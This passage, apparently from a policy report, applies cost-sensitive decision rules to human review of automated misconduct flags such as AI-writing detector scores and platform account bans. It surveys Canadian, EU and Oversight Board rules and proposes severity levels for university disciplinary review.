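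The 71% figure deserves suspicion, since an institution with careless reviewers could use it to justify penalising more people automatically. But the error rates a and b are not fixed. Suppose a more thorough review takes five times as long but cuts a from 0.2 to 0.05. For an expulsion at p = 0.95, its expected loss is 5 + 2.5 + 4.75 = 12.25, compared with 15.75 for the quick review. When penalties are severe, the better response to careless review is usually to make it more thorough.

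### When the probability is a range

As with a finding, a range for p matters only if it crosses a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about Chow's rule.

The reviewer of the history essay put the probability that AI wrote it between 8% and 77%. Suppose the university is considering a warning and could send the file to a second reviewer, with the same a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. The first reviewer's range includes both thresholds for a warning, 10% and 71%, so each of the three actions has the lowest expected loss somewhere in that range.

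| Action | Cost at 8% | Cost at 77% | Highest cost in the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold | 18.4 | 4.6 | 18.4 |
| Dismiss | 4 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Review | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Sending the file to the second reviewer minimizes the worst-case loss. At either end of the range, the loss is only about one review more than with the best action, while a wrong guess about p could add 14 or 34 reviews. If the penalty were expulsion, the same range would lie entirely below 82%, and the university should dismiss the case.

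*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) applies the same worst-case principle to predictions. Its method also widens the range when the training data has few similar cases. It keeps every probability that makes the outcomes of those cases at least α times as likely as the best-fitting probability does. For example, if 19 of 20 similar flags were right, the best-fitting probability is 95%, and with α = 0.15 the range runs from about 80% to 99.7%. If 1,900 of 2,000 were right, the range shrinks to about 94% to 96%. The method avoided catastrophic decisions in the paper's experiments and lost little average performance, but none of the experiments involved disputes about misconduct.

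In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) point out that Chow's rule assumes the probabilities are known. They propose that a model should abstain when a lack of training data makes its prediction much worse than the best possible one. Under their rule, a model that had seen plenty of essays like the disputed one and still gave 50% would not abstain, because more training data wouldn't help. The rule is therefore more useful to a developer deciding where to collect data than to a reviewer, who can ask for the essay's drafts.

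The estimate of whether to defer can itself be uncertain. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) has the component that decides whether to defer return a prediction set, which can contain both "defer" and "do not defer". For severe penalties, an institution can treat a set containing both as a reason to review.

### When the readings conflict

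If a rule has two reasonable readings, p can differ between them, and so can the action with the lowest expected loss. When both readings lead to the same action, a reviewer doesn't have to choose between them before acting. When they lead to different actions, the case needs review, and the remaining decision is which kind.

The student whose screen recording proves that she used only grammar correction has p = 0 if the "no AI" rule allows grammar correction and p = 1 if it doesn't. If we averaged these to 50%, the calculation for a warning would favour a review, but another look at the facts would incur r without changing anything.

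She needs a ruling from whoever is responsible for the rule. A ruling may cost far more than one review, but it can settle many cases. If a committee meeting costs as much as 30 reviews and a dozen pending cases depend on the answer, the ruling costs the equivalent of 2.5 reviews per case. Later cases can use it at no extra cost. The university should judge work handed in before the ruling by the reading that favours the student, if that reading was reasonable.

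### Too few reviewers

The calculations so far apply when there are enough reviewers for every case worth reviewing. If there are too few, the institution should rank cases by expected saving, which is the lowest loss from any automatic action minus the loss from a review. The table ranks six invented cases, again with M = 50, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1.

| Case | p | W | Cheapest automatic action | Cost of review | Saving |
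|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expulsion | 95% | 1,000 | Dismiss, 47.5 | 15.75 | 31.75 |
| Failed course | 80% | 200 | Uphold or dismiss, 40 | 13 | 27 |
| Warning | 50% | 20 | Uphold, 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion | 99% | 1,000 | Uphold, 10 | 7.95 | 2.05 |
| Warning | 95% | 20 | Uphold, 1 | 5.95 | −4.95 |
| Expulsion | 60% | 1,000 | Dismiss, 30 | 84 | −54 |

If the university has time for two reviews, it should review the top two cases. Sorting the queue by how close p is to 50% would put a warning first and the 60% expulsion second, even though reviewing that expulsion does more harm than good. If some reviews take longer than others, it is better to rank cases by the saving divided by the review time.

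The ranking also leaves an expulsion case at 99% to the software if only two or three reviews are available. An institution that wants a person to review every expulsion has to set aside time for those cases first, then rank the rest.

Chow considered scarce review as early as 1957, proposing that a designer could minimise errors for a given rejection rate instead of assigning costs. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this version when nobody can estimate the cost of a review and the main constraint is how fast reviewers work. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove that when cases are ranked by saving, each further review saves no more than the one before. The first few reviewers an institution hires are therefore the most valuable.

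Capacity is a matter of time as well as numbers. If λ cases arrive per day, the system sends a share s of them to review, and each of k reviewers can handle μ cases a day, the queue stays under control only if

λs / (kμ) < 1,

a condition that Singh and colleagues take from queueing theory. Suppose a platform gets 10,000 flags a day, sends 10% of them to review, and has ten reviewers who each handle 100 a day. On average they can just keep up, but they lose time on quiet days that they can't recover on busy ones, so the backlog grows without limit.

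Waiting for review adds to the expected loss, and who bears that loss depends on whether the ban applies in the meantime. For example, a permanent ban might have W = 1,000 and p = 0.95, with each day of the ban adding a loss of 20 if the owner is innocent. If the ban applies while the case waits, each day adds 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected loss from review. That loss starts at 15.75, so after about 32 days it exceeds the expected loss of 47.5 from dismissing the flag at once. If the account stays open instead, the loss from waiting falls on the people a real fraudster could harm.

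*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem at the scale of a large platform. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers for the spring of 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds for a post's estimated harmfulness and send everything between them to review. Lykouris and Weng find that these thresholds ignore the length of the review queue, so reviewers are overwhelmed when borderline posts surge and idle when few arrive. They also find that the thresholds use only the average harm of each type of post. Suppose one type is equally likely to do harm of 1 or good of 1, while another has a 60% chance of doing harm of 10 and a 40% chance of doing good of 10. Only the first type is borderline on average, but the best automatic decision loses an average of 4 per post on the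 second type and 0.5 on the first.

Their alternative sends a post to review only if the loss avoided would be greater than the delay to other posts, which they estimate from the number of similar posts already waiting. A post therefore needs a larger avoidable loss to be reviewed when the queue is long. They prove that the average loss relative to an ideal system grows with the square root of the time posts stay in circulation. For systems that rely only on AI or only on people, it can grow in direct proportion to that time. The proof assumes that human reviewers always see the true harm, so it does not cover a = 0.2.

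Lykouris and Weng also note that a platform learns the truth only about posts that someone reviews. If reviewers see only doubtful cases, nobody finds out when the software misclassifies a kind of post with high confidence. They therefore reserve a place in the queue for posts chosen mainly for what the system can learn from them. An integrity office needs something similar, because it can't estimate p for flags that it always upholds without reading them.

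### Two experiments from 2026

Yu and colleagues tested these rules on a task with known answers, predicting from weather and river flow whether the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the penalty for a missed warm day at 100, for a false alarm at 3 and for a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to a person if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a prediction of "too warm" if that chance is more than 33%. They compared several policies on 1,208 days, with simulated reviewers who made no mistakes.

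| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review, decision threshold adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's own confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| Separate model that predicts the classifier's errors | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Hand-made rule that caught 93.2% of the errors | 74.8% | 1.244 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1 |

Chow's rule had the lowest expected loss, counting both errors and reviews. The separate model ranked days by their risk of error slightly better, but this did not lower its loss, partly because it had too little data to estimate risks as low as 1%. The hand-made rule caught the most errors but had a higher loss than reviewing every day. Counting caught errors treats a missed warm day and a false alarm as equally important, which is the same flaw as judging reviewers by accuracy.

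Chow's rule did well here because the classifier's confidence was well calibrated. The separate model had a lower cost than Chow's rule with six of 12 other classifiers. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, the daily cost was 1.478 under Chow's rule and 0.566 under the separate model. An institution should therefore check calibration on its own cases before it applies the formula to a vendor's scores.

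The researchers also simulated reviewers who made mistakes. The classifier was right on about 93% of the days that the separate model sent to review, so a reviewer had to be more accurate than that to raise overall accuracy. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, a policy that accounted for their mistakes sent them fewer days and had a cost of 1.563 per day, compared with 1.994 for a policy that treated them as perfect.

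Singh and colleagues used prediction sets to decide which cases a person should review. The system acted on the label when the set contained exactly one, and sent the case to a person when it contained both labels or none. They set the penalty for a false alarm at 1, a missed case at 10 and a review at 0.5. Across 15 datasets and 3,150 runs, a version of this method adjusted for these penalties had an average penalty of 0.313 per case. Automatic decisions averaged 0.682 with the usual 50% threshold and 0.510 with a threshold adjusted for the penalties.

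The exact size of that saving is doubtful. A table in the same paper lists the adjusted threshold's cost as 0.340 instead of 0.510 and doesn't explain the difference. It also lists a cost of only 0.021 for the prediction-set method, which sends 71.9% of cases to review. That is possible only if reviews are free, because at 0.5 each they alone would cost 0.36.

However, their method for finding the break-even price of a review is sound. The break-even price is the error costs that the review system saves per case, divided by the share of cases it sends to people. If the system saves 0.3 per case and sends 30% to review, it lowers total costs as long as a review costs less than 1. In their experiments, the break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a missed case rose from 5 to 50. The savings disappeared when reviewers were wrong in at least 18% of the cases they received.

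In both experiments, the reviewers were simulated and a miss was the more serious mistake, whereas in a disciplinary dispute a wrongful penalty is usually worse. The formulas work whichever mistake is worse, but the thresholds and savings from these experiments don't apply to misconduct cases.

### Who sets the costs

Nobody can measure W directly. A student may think a wrongful expulsion is as bad as 10,000 reviews, while a finance office may say 300. They don't need to agree on a number, because many values of W lead to the same action. With p = 0.95, M = 50, a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, review has the lowest expected loss for every W between about 144 and 4,175. The finance office's figure therefore favours review, and the student's, which is above that range, favours dismissal. Neither supports automatic expulsion. An institution can run the calculation with each party's figures and debate them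 only in cases where they lead to different actions.

Another way to avoid assigning a weight to each kind of mistake is to set a target, such as "at most 1% of automatic penalties may be wrong", and automate as many decisions as the target allows. Franc and colleagues prove that this leads to the same form of rule as using weights, which is to rank cases by expected loss and set a cutoff. Fixing the share of cases that go to review also leads to this form of rule. A target is easier to explain to a student union than W = 1,000, but choosing 1% rather than 2% is still a value judgement.

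Even if everyone agreed on the figures, a harder problem would remain, because the university pays for the review while a wrongful expulsion harms the student. An office that counts only its own expenses will set W at roughly the price of a complaint, and under the formula it should then automate nearly everything. Adding up losses across people also hides how much they differ, since failing a course may mean a lost summer for one student and a lost visa for another.

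A university can still choose W out of self-interest, but the formula makes that choice visible. A university that never reviews flags has also put a value on wrongful penalties, though nobody can see it. If the university publishes W, M and r and lets students help set them, a student can object that a W of 20 is too low for a warning that stays on her record. She can also ask for a higher W in her own case by showing what the penalty would do to her.

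### Cases unlike the training data

The formula depends on an accurate p, and p is least reliable for the people who most need a review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule is no longer the best rule when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help with errors typical of a class, but not with a case unlike any in the classifier's training data.

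*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), distinguishes two reasons for a classifier to reject a case. The case may be ambiguous, so that similar cases have different labels, or it may be novel, so that there are hardly any similar cases. Most common classifiers learn only where the border between the labels lies, so they can detect ambiguity but may assign very high confidence to a novel case that is far from the border. An essay that an autistic student wrote in an unusual style could get a score of 99% for that reason.

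Yu and colleagues applied their Columbia River classifier to ten stations on other rivers, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station. Because the classifier's confidence scores stayed high, Chow's rule still sent only 8% to 36% of days to review, and the rule was never the cheapest policy.

The remedy is a separate check that measures how far a case is from the training data and sends distant cases to a person, whatever p is. In the river experiment, such a check classified every day at all ten stations as unfamiliar and sent them all to review. With perfect reviewers and no limit on their time, this policy had the lowest loss at eight stations. It worked only because it bypassed the classifier entirely, and when the researchers limited the number of reviews, the check did not reliably pick the right days to review. If a university's check sends every second-language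 essay to review, its detector isn't ready for those essays, and the university should test the detector on them or stop using it for them.

### Harms that should not be traded

Some people hold that an institution may not expel an innocent student to save staff time, however much time it saves. On this view, it is a mistake even to assign a wrongful expulsion a value that can be weighed against staff time.

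Taken literally, the view rules out human review as well as automatic penalties. If W is infinite, upholding a flag has an infinite expected loss unless p is exactly 1. So does sending the case to review, because every reviewer sometimes upholds a wrong flag. The only option left is to dismiss every case. Few people who object to putting a number on expulsions want a university that can't expel anyone, and any disciplinary system carries some risk to innocent people.

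A weaker version of the objection is right, so the formula needs a limit. The formula would treat the three classes in the earlier example alike because the probability of guilt was 91% in each, even though an innocent student's risk of a penalty ranged from 1% to 100%. An institution can cap that risk before applying the formula. If it flags a share f of innocent essays and sends every flag to review, the risk for each innocent essay is f × a. With f = 1% and a = 0.2, the risk is 0.2% per essay, or about 8% across a degree with 40 essays if the mistakes are independent. If the mistakes come from a student's own style, the risk falls on fewer students and is much higher for them.

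A cap of 1 in 10,000 per essay would require reviewers who uphold at most one wrong flag in a hundred, or a rule that expulsion needs evidence the detector could not have produced. The institution can also forbid automatic expulsion, whatever p is. Neither limit is weighed against staff time, and the institution can still use the cost calculation to divide the reviewers' remaining hours among the cases that the limits leave open.

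## Setting review requirements by the severity of the consequence

A review requirement specifies who must examine a case, on what evidence and with what powers, before a consequence takes effect. A ban on automatic expulsion is a simple example. Institutions usually sort consequences into a few levels of severity and set a review procedure for each. They could instead calculate the expected loss in every case, which would make better use of reviewers' time if the figures were accurate.

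People can know fixed review levels in advance. A student can read in September that nobody will expel her without a hearing, even though she can't know what probability a reviewer would assign to her essay. Fixed levels are also easier to audit. An auditor can check from the signatures whether enough people reviewed every expulsion, but would struggle to check whether a wrongful expulsion should count as much as 1,000 reviews or 700. Fixed levels are also harder to get around. When review depends on the estimated probability of guilt, an official who wants to skip it can usually find a reason to raise the estimate a little.

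Newby benefited from a fixed rule in Adelphi's code, which promised him an adviser of his choice. Marber could therefore find that the university had broken the rule without deciding who wrote the essay. If the code had promised only a procedure proportionate to the expected loss, she would have had to redo the university's calculation to find a violation. A court that asks only whether a decision was arbitrary would probably have let that calculation stand.

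### What makes a consequence severe

Severity has several parts, which don't always go together.

- *Size of the harm.* A zero on a quiz costs a student less than a zero on a dissertation.
- *Reversibility.* A university can restore a mark, but not a place on an exchange programme that has already begun.
- *Duration.* A week without an account is a nuisance, while a year without one can end a business.
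- *Who bears it.* A ban does more harm to someone who sells lessons through the account than to someone who posts holiday pictures.
- *Repair by appeal.* A successful appeal may or may not put the person back where they would have been.

Reversing a decision doesn't necessarily repair the harm it caused. Meta could restore Hanson's accounts, but that wouldn't bring back any business lost while they were closed. Newby waited almost 14 months for a court to annul the finding against him, and an appeal that slow can't make up for a missed term. An institution can therefore make the same penalty less severe by imposing it only after the appeal is over.

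The level of review should match the worst of the five parts, not their average. A permanent note on a transcript, for example, may do no harm for years, until an employer asks to see the transcript.

The severity of the penalty is also separate from the severity of the suspected offence. In the cost calculation, the penalty determines W and the offence determines M. The minimum review should depend on the severity of the penalty, because the penalty is what an innocent person would suffer. The seriousness of a suspected offence is a reason to act quickly, but it is not evidence that the person committed it.

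Careless review does the most harm when the accusation is most serious. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) summarises public comments in which many users said that Meta had permanently banned them over child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. Many commenters also said that decisions seemed automatic, even on appeal. These are complaints rather than findings, but if even some are accurate, those users received the heaviest penalty and a terrible label, perhaps without anyone looking at their posts.

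### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has used severity levels since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete a questionnaire before it uses software to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The questionnaire puts the project into one of four levels.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a scoring system with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about consultation and precautions, worth up to 77. If the project earns at least 80% of those 77 points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. The table combines the current bands with the descriptions and duties in the directive's 2023 text.

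| Level | Score | Typical impact | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, reversible and brief | None required |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, probably reversible, short-term | None required |
| III | 51–75% | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | People take part at set points, and a person makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, irreversible, permanent | Same as Level III |

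A department's most senior official can approve a Level III system, but a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. At least two qualified experts must examine a Level IV system, compared with one at Levels II and III.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that people be able to override the system at every level and, at Levels III and IV, also check its output for accuracy and appropriateness. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the government amended the directive in June 2025 to improve testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper, still describes a final human decision as the rule for the top two levels.

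It is hard to avoid the directive by calling the software merely advisory. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when the software only shows an official a score. The guide also counts launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. A university that copied this approach would have to assess its detector even if a flag could only start an inquiry.

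The scoring is a weaker model to copy, because low scores elsewhere can offset a severe consequence. Questions about impact account for at most 52 of the 169 points and the question about the type of decision for 8, while questions about data account for up to 55. A project could get all 60 points for impact and decision, plus a fifth of the points everywhere else, and still reach only 48%, which is Level II. The deduction for precautions can also lower the level. A project with 90 risk points is at 53%, in Level III. Deducting 15% leaves 76.5 points, or 45%, which moves the project to Level II, where a human decision is not required.

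The score also applies to a whole system, so a detector that can lead to both warnings and expulsions gets a single level for both. An institution that handles disputes should assign levels to the consequences instead.

### Human oversight in EU law

The EU's AI Act sets requirements by the kind of system. For systems it classes as high-risk, *Article 14* requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and how people use it. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Unlike the Canadian rule, Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to make every final decision.

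The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose each of them would confirm a wrong match 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm it only 4% of the time. If both look at the same blurred image, their mistakes probably aren't independent, and the risk that both confirm a wrong match is higher.

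EU or national law can drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum on the grounds that it is disproportionate. A wrong match in those settings can lead to arrest or refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the second check for some of the people who need it most.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Education is a listed area, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every system used in a listed area is high-risk, so a university would have to check whether its detector is. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties apply to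 a system already on the market by the new date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts automated decisions according to their effect on the person. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) summarises Article 22 as prohibiting decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, with three exceptions. An institution might try to avoid the prohibition by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends.

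In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on a similar problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if officers at a European university nearly always follow a detector, producing the detector's score might count as the decision, even if an officer signs the letter. The case was about credit, so a court would still have to decide whether the ruling applies to universities' use of detectors.

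The law firm Ropes & Gray reports a finding by the UK's data protection regulator that employers often think they are using "decision support" when the tool in practice decides alone. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the decisions, which is a stricter test than whether a person signed them. Its *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026) recommends more formal and robust oversight where the risk is high, and accepts lighter checks where it is low.

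The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. *Unequal Uncertainty* explains that a 2025 law makes most solely automated decisions lawful by default, unless they rely on especially sensitive data such as health records. The person affected must be able to learn about the decision, respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. These safeguards can work well when an appeal can undo the penalty, but they are much weaker when the penalty does its damage before anyone reads the appeal.

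### The Oversight Board on permanent bans

The Oversight Board's first decision about a disabled account, published on 4 June 2026, concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers. Two of his posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, before banning him permanently. The Board agreed with the ban because the threats were credible and the earlier penalties had not changed his behaviour.

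The Board was much more critical of the system behind the ban. Meta can disable an account after one "egregious" violation or after enough strikes for lesser ones. For an egregious violation, its only options are a permanent ban or letting ordinary strikes accumulate. The Board suggested adding a long but time-limited suspension for cases with mitigating factors.

Instagram's penalties short of a ban are also too weak. The only one Meta told the Board it uses stops users from broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. The Board proposed a read-only mode that would stop users from posting for a set period. Users also can't easily tell how close they are to a penalty, because one Meta page lists a 30-day restriction on creating content at five strikes and another lists it at ten.

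These gaps matter for human review as well as for fairness. A reviewer who is fairly sure of a serious violation, but not sure enough for a permanent ban, needs an intermediate penalty. Without one, the reviewer must either risk a great injustice or do almost nothing.

The Board objected to handling an appeal by running the same decision through the same automated process and expecting a different result. It asked platforms to let users explain themselves in writing and to prioritise human review in "edge cases", especially for bans after a single violation. Because the case was a pilot, these are principles and not formal recommendations to Meta. The Board didn't define an edge case, so a platform that adopts the principle has to decide which cases count.

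### Four levels for an institution

The table is a proposal for a university. It combines the Canadian idea of levels with the earlier rule that a score can start an inquiry but can't by itself justify a penalty. The deadlines are starting points that a university should adjust to its calendar.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to an innocent person | Slight and brief | Moderate, and a quick appeal repairs it | Serious or hard to reverse | Very serious, permanent or beyond repair |
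| Example | Reminder of the rule, with no finding | Warning on record | Failed course | Expulsion |
| What software may do alone | Send the reminder | Request a review | Request a review | Request a review |
| Evidence | A flag from a detector tested on similar work | The flag and one corroborating fact | The flag and two corroborating facts from different sources | Enough to prove the violation without the flag |
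| Reviewers | None, unless the student asks | One, who did not make the accusation | One from another department, and a second if the case is uncertain | Three from other departments, after a hearing |
| Decision after notice | 5 working days from a request | 10 working days | 20 working days | 30 working days |
| Appeal | Not needed | To a new person | To a new person from another department | To a body outside the university |
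| While the case is open | No restriction | No warning on record | Mark on hold | Student stays enrolled, with limits only to prevent danger |

At every level above the first, reviewers see the whole file and can dismiss the case, ask for more evidence or choose a lighter penalty. Penalties at Levels 3 and 4 take effect only after the appeal is over. If the university misses its deadline, the case lapses, unless the student caused the delay or someone is in danger.

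How the reviewers vote matters more than how many there are. The next table uses the invented figures from the cost calculation for an expulsion. The flag is 95% likely to be right, and each reviewer upholds 20% of wrong flags and dismisses 10% of right ones. The table assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently and that each reviewer adds the cost of one review.

| Reviewers | Wrong flags upheld | Right flags dismissed | Expected loss |
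|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 10% | 15.8 |
| Two, who must agree to uphold | 4% | 19% | 13.0 |
| Three, by majority | 10.4% | 2.8% | 9.5 |
| Three, who must all agree to uphold | 0.8% | 27.1% | 16.3 |

Deciding by a majority of three reviewers has the lowest expected loss, but it would still expel one in ten of the innocent students who reached the panel. Requiring all three to agree cuts that to fewer than one in a hundred, which is enough to meet the earlier cap of 1 in 10,000 per essay. A university that accepts the cap should require unanimity for expulsion and allow a majority to impose a lighter penalty, so that a student who broke the rule doesn't go unpunished because one reviewer had doubts. The reviewers should each write down a provisional view before they meet, to keep their mistakes as independent as possible.

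### A warning, a failed course and an expulsion

Suppose a detector flags a first-year student's reflective journal, and the version history shows a 300-word passage pasted in one step. The penalty is a warning that expires at the end of the year, so the case is at Level 2. The lecturer who reported the student can't review it. Someone from the integrity office asks the student where the passage came from and decides within ten working days. If she pasted it from her own notes and can produce them, the paste no longer corroborates the detector's flag, and the case is dropped.

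The student with the disputed lab report could fail the course, which is a Level 3 consequence. Her flag is 71% or 95% reliable, depending on the group, and neither figure is high enough to fail her on the flag alone. The reviewer also needs two corroborating facts from different sources, such as an unexplained pasted passage and an interview soon after submission in which she couldn't explain her results. While the case is open, the university puts her mark on hold instead of recording a zero, so she can register for the next course. If the reviewer finds only one such fact, the university can't fail her but can still give her a warning.

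A final-year student with an earlier finding against him might face expulsion if he is accused of having AI write his whole dissertation. The classifier's flag can be a reason to open the case, but the panel must be able to prove the violation without it, for instance from messages in which he describes what he did. If the earlier finding is part of the reason for expelling him, the panel must check that finding too, because it may rest on weaker evidence that was enough for a warning.

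The same problem arises when a platform bans accounts for accumulated strikes. If each strike had the 91% reliability that Meta reports for removals on Facebook, and mistakes were independent, a set of ten strikes would include at least one mistake 61% of the time. An account with exactly ten strikes would then have reached a ten-strike limit by mistake. A person should therefore recheck the strikes before the ban, even if each one was too minor to need review on its own.

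A platform probably can't convene three people for every permanent ban, but it can still use the same levels: Level 1 for removing a single post without a strike, Level 2 for a strike, Level 3 for a suspension and Level 4 for a permanent ban. If it has too few trained reviewers for permanent bans, it can impose temporary suspensions instead until it has enough.

### When waiting is dangerous

A victim may suffer while waiting for review. In the Oversight Board's case, Meta did not promptly review either bullseye post, and the journalist had to complain to employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed only a post that insulted her. It acted on the threats after her second. The Board called the risk to her intolerable and said that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse. It also found the delay unfair to the account's owner, who might have changed his behaviour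 if Meta had responded sooner.

A temporary measure can protect the victim without settling the case. Let H be the daily harm to the victim if the threat is real, and h the daily harm to the account's owner from a restriction if it isn't. If p is the probability that the threat is real, and the restriction would prevent the harm, restricting the account is the better choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)h, or

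p > h / (h + H).

If a day of exposure to a real threat is 20 times as bad as a day in read-only mode, the platform should restrict the account once p, the probability that the threat is real, is above 1/21, or about 5%. A 5% probability is far too low to justify a permanent ban, so restrictions and bans need separate standards of evidence.

Such a low standard is safe only if the measure is limited. It should stop only the dangerous activity, leave no finding on record, and end after a fixed time, such as 72 hours, unless someone who has read the file renews it. An institution should also set the measure's severity level by the longest it could last. Being barred from a laboratory for three days is a nuisance to a student, but over a whole term it can keep her from completing the course.

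Few essay disputes involve any danger. A university can withhold a mark while it investigates whether a student used a chatbot, but it usually has no safety reason to suspend her in the meantime.

### Putting a case in too low a level

Institutions have an incentive to classify consequences as minor, because the higher levels take more work. The Canadian tool makes this unnecessarily easy, because departments assess their own projects and its instructions require them to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that knows little about a system's effects may therefore get a lower level than one that has studied them. To partly make up for this, departments must repeat the assessment before the system goes into use, and they must publish the final results.

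A better default is to assign unknown effects the highest plausible level until someone shows that they are less severe. The level should also reflect everything that can follow from a decision. Newby's penalty looked like just a workshop, which might be rated Level 2, but he would have been unable to register for classes if he missed it. That would put the case at Level 3, which requires a reviewer from another department and a different person to hear any appeal.

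The person affected should be able to challenge the severity level assigned to their case, since they often know of consequences that the institution doesn't, such as losing a scholarship after any finding of misconduct. The institution should raise the level when such a consequence is likely. It should also publish how many cases it handles at each level, which would make it easy to spot a sudden rise in "warnings" just below the threshold for a proper review.

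### Adding a trigger for uncertain cases

Fixed levels also require the same number of reviewers for strong and weak cases, and no single number suits both. One student facing a failed course may have admitted everything, while another's file may leave the probability of a violation anywhere between 8% and 77%. If wrongly failing a student counts as much as 200 reviews, adding a second reviewer who must also agree lowers the expected loss from 13 to 11.2 when the flag is 80% likely to be right. When the flag is 95% likely to be right, it raises the expected loss from 7.8 to 11.4, mainly because more real violations go unpunished.

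The remedy is a second trigger, based on the uncertainty of the case. Severity sets the minimum review, and uncertainty can add to it. For the trigger to work, it has to depend on facts in the record and not on whether the reviewer feels unsure, because an overconfident reviewer would never use it. A university could apply it whenever

- the range for the probability of a violation includes the standard for a finding, such as 50%
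- the finding would change with another defensible choice of group
- equally accurate detectors disagree about the work
- nobody has tested the detector on work like this
- two reasonable readings of the rule lead to different verdicts.

These are also a workable definition of the Oversight Board's "edge cases".

The extra review that the trigger adds should fit the kind of doubt. If readings of the rule conflict, the case goes to whoever is responsible for the rule. If the facts are in doubt, the reviewer must first seek the evidence listed in the record as most likely to settle them. For a warning, this search is usually enough, and the university should drop the case if the doubt remains. For a failed course, a second reviewer then examines the file separately, and both must agree to uphold the flag. For an expulsion, the panel can't impose the penalty while the range still includes the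 standard for a finding, even if every member is convinced.

The extra work can be modest. Suppose a university hears 40 disputes a year, of which 24 could bring a warning, 12 a failed course and 4 an expulsion. With one review for each warning or failed-course case and three for each expulsion case, the minimum is 48 individual reviews. If a third of the failed-course cases need a second reviewer, the total rises to 52.

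The trigger should never reduce the review below the minimum for the severity level, because detectors can misclassify unfamiliar writing with high confidence. A student who was promised a hearing before expulsion should get one even when the evidence looks overwhelming, since the hearing may be her first chance to explain it.

The trigger will probably apply more often to second-language writers and other groups for whom the detector's error rates are poorly known. This gives them more protection but can delay their results, so the second reviewer should work within the original 20 days. The university should also count how often each group meets the trigger, and test the detector on the work of any group that meets it unusually often.

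## Checking that human review can change the outcome

A university can appoint several reviewers, give them the right powers and still uphold nearly all of its wrong flags if the reviewers go along with the detector. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider human oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. An institution can check its own review for this problem by looking at its records and running a few tests.

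### How review fails

The best-documented failure is automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes London police officers who judged a face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Earlier research reviewed in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) suggests that people defer to the system more when they are short of time or the task is complex, and less when they have to answer to others for the decision.

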